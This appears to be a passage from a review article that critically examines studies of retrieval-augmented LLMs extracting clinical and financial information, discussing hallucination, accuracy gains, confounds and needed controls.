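According to the abstract, retrieval improved the model's performance and reduced hallucination. The evidence for better performance comes only from the summaries, and there were just 25. The abstract does not give hallucination counts with and without retrieval. The model was most likely to hallucinate when a note did not state a detail explicitly.

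The later paper *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025) states in a table that retrieval improved both summarization and the extraction of risk factors. The claim about extraction contradicts the original study's abstract.

#### Retrieval or fine-tuning

Members of the same group then compared retrieval with fine-tuning on a newer model, Llama 3.1-8B, in *Adapting Generative Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Vithanage, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They extracted signs of agitation and risk factors for malnutrition from nursing notes. They tried prompts with and without a few fixed examples, and added either retrieval or fine-tuning. The table shows the reported improvements.

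| Change | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add retrieval to a prompt without examples | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Add retrieval to a prompt with examples | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| Fine-tune, prompt without examples | 33% | 31% | 29% |
| Fine-tune, prompt with examples | 11% | 14% | 18% |

Retrieval combined with fixed examples did about as well as fine-tuning without examples. Fine-tuning tended to score higher, but the difference was not significant. This is a good practical argument for retrieval, which used far less data. The retrieval stores held 83 short notes for agitation and 37 for malnutrition, while fine-tuning used about 3,000 labelled notes for each task.

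It is less clear why retrieval helped only when the prompt already had examples. Vithanage, Deng and colleagues suggest that the model needs examples before it can use retrieved material. Another possible explanation is that the search returned much the same entries for every nursing note. The query included the prompt as well as the note, and the agitation prompt lists 83 symptoms, so this fixed text may have outweighed the note. The gain would then come from having more material in the prompt rather than from its similarity to the note. A control with randomly chosen entries would test this.

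The scoring also accepted equivalent wording, such as "refuse meals" for "reject meals". That is sensible for nursing use, but it means the study can't show whether retrieval helps the model find exactly where an extracted phrase starts and ends.

### Checking stroke records in Seoul

A search can also come after extraction, to check the values. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, tested this on the records of 1,166 emergency patients with suspected stroke. The notes mix Korean and English and contain many abbreviations. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first extracted values such as hypertension, previous stroke and the severity of symptoms. The values then went through three checks:

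| Stage | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First extraction | 64.9 | 0.555 |
| Rules check formats and ranges | 74.8 | 0.701 |
| Model checks each value against three retrieved passages | 86.0 | 0.813 |
| Clinicians review selected records | 97.0 | 0.920 |

The 11-point gain at the retrieval stage is large, but that stage also gave the model a second chance to answer. The whole of every note had fitted into the first prompt, so the model had already seen the retrieved passages. They may have directed its attention to the right sentence, or it may have done better because it was asked about one value at a time. Asking the model to check each value against the whole note would distinguish between these explanations.

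The program also sent a record to a clinician when the search found no passage similar enough to the extracted value. It flagged 14 records this way, and 11 of them contained errors, compared with seven of 182 randomly chosen unflagged records. A weak search result may therefore be a good warning sign, though 14 records are too few to say how good.

The clinicians' corrections alone don't explain the final accuracy of 97.0%. Clinicians found errors in 76 of the records they reviewed, or 6.5% of all records. Correcting every value in those 76 records could raise accuracy by at most 6.5 points, but accuracy rose by 11. The researchers also used the corrections to train the model further, which may account for the rest. If so, they may have tested the model on some of the same records they trained it on.

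Only 9% of the errors the clinicians found were hallucinations. Ambiguous descriptions accounted for 45%, timing for 28% and abbreviations for 18%. The abbreviation "CA", for example, could mean cancer or cardiac arrest. Retrieving the sentence that contains "CA" doesn't help unless the sentence also makes the meaning clear.

### Realistic emergency dialogues

Moser, Bender and Sariyar (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automating Emergency Medicine Documentation Using LLMs*, studied extraction when the same facts appear in less orderly text. An LLM turned altered data from 100 emergency patients into simple, simulated English dialogues between patients and ambulance crews. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the dialogues in German to sound more natural, roughly doubling their length. After translation back into English, a search retrieved the 12 most relevant 200-character chunks for each kind of information,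 and Llama 3 8B extracted the values.

Reported precision for diagnoses fell from 86.87% on the simple dialogues to 60.82% on the natural ones, while recall stayed at 100%. The researchers defined both measures unusually. They counted a false positive when the model's answer lacked the correct value, and a false negative only when the model found nothing relevant. The table gives recall in the usual sense, calculated from the published figures.

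| Information | Simple dialogues (%) | Natural dialogues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 86.9 | 60.8 |
| Main complaint | 75.8 | 79.4 |
| Medication reported by the patient | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| Blood pressure | 98.7 | 72.2 |
| Pain score | 100 | 54.6 |

The system missed far more values in the natural dialogues, but the search and the model may not have caused all of the misses. Moser and colleagues believe that the rewriting removed some clinical details and that translation may have lost others. Checking whether each value survived the rewriting would give a fairer score.

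The experiment also didn't test the system without retrieval, although Llama 3 could have read most of the natural dialogues whole, since they averaged about 4,000 tokens. The results therefore show that a system that does well on tidy text may do worse on untidy text, but not whether retrieval makes that drop larger or smaller.

### Company earnings calls

*Towards reducing hallucination in extracting information from financial reports* (Sarmah and Mehta, 2023), an early finance study, has a similar gap. It tested five models, all now old, on 400 questions about the earnings calls of 50 Indian companies. Both versions of its system used retrieval and differed only in a filter that limited the search to the right company. Without it, a question about the business outlook could match a passage from any of the 50.

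The filter barely changed how closely the answers matched the correct ones. On one measure of similarity, PaLM 2's score went from 0.59 to 0.60 and Llama 2's from 0.54 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that the filter significantly reduced hallucination, but they did not count hallucinations.

A filter that limits each search to the patient's own note is still sensible, especially for medical records. The Seoul system kept sentences from all 1,166 patients in one index, so an unfiltered search could return another patient's history of stroke, giving the model apparent evidence for a false value.

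### Isolating retrieval in a working system

People who build such systems have good reason to add several safeguards at once. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation*, an article on monitoring the safety of medicines, recommends combining LLMs with retrieval, restricted vocabularies and format checks. A hospital that wants fewer errors may not need to know which safeguard reduced them, unless it is deciding which ones to pay for or copying only one part of someone else's system.

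*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* shows how to isolate the effect of retrieval, although it tested question answering rather than information extraction. The researchers first compared a model that could search a German guideline on mouth cancer with different models that could not, which mixed the effect of retrieval with differences between the models. They then ran each base model with and without access to the guideline.

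The Berlin study could apply the same principle by comparing four versions: no additions, retrieved passages only, expert instructions only, and both. All four would use one prompt per item, extract the same variables and leave the calculation to the same program. Comparing the last two would show whether retrieved literature adds anything once a hospital has written good instructions.

Such a test would still not show how well a system works in daily use. The Berlin and Seoul studies ran their models on old records, as did *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, in which a system with retrieval outperformed a prompt-only model at judging how urgently patients needed care. The triage paper calls for prospective studies at several hospitals. *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical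 notes*, which tested an LLM on the notes of cancer patients, also recommends prospective evaluation under supervision.

A prospective study could measure demands on clinicians' time that old records don't show. The Seoul system took 8.3 seconds per record, whereas Kim and colleagues put manual extraction at 15 to 30 minutes. The 8.3 seconds excludes the time clinicians spend checking flagged records, and the researchers expect to flag 8% to 9% of records in regular use. Retrieval might shorten those checks if it also displays the sentence each value came from, even where it doesn't make the extraction more accurate.
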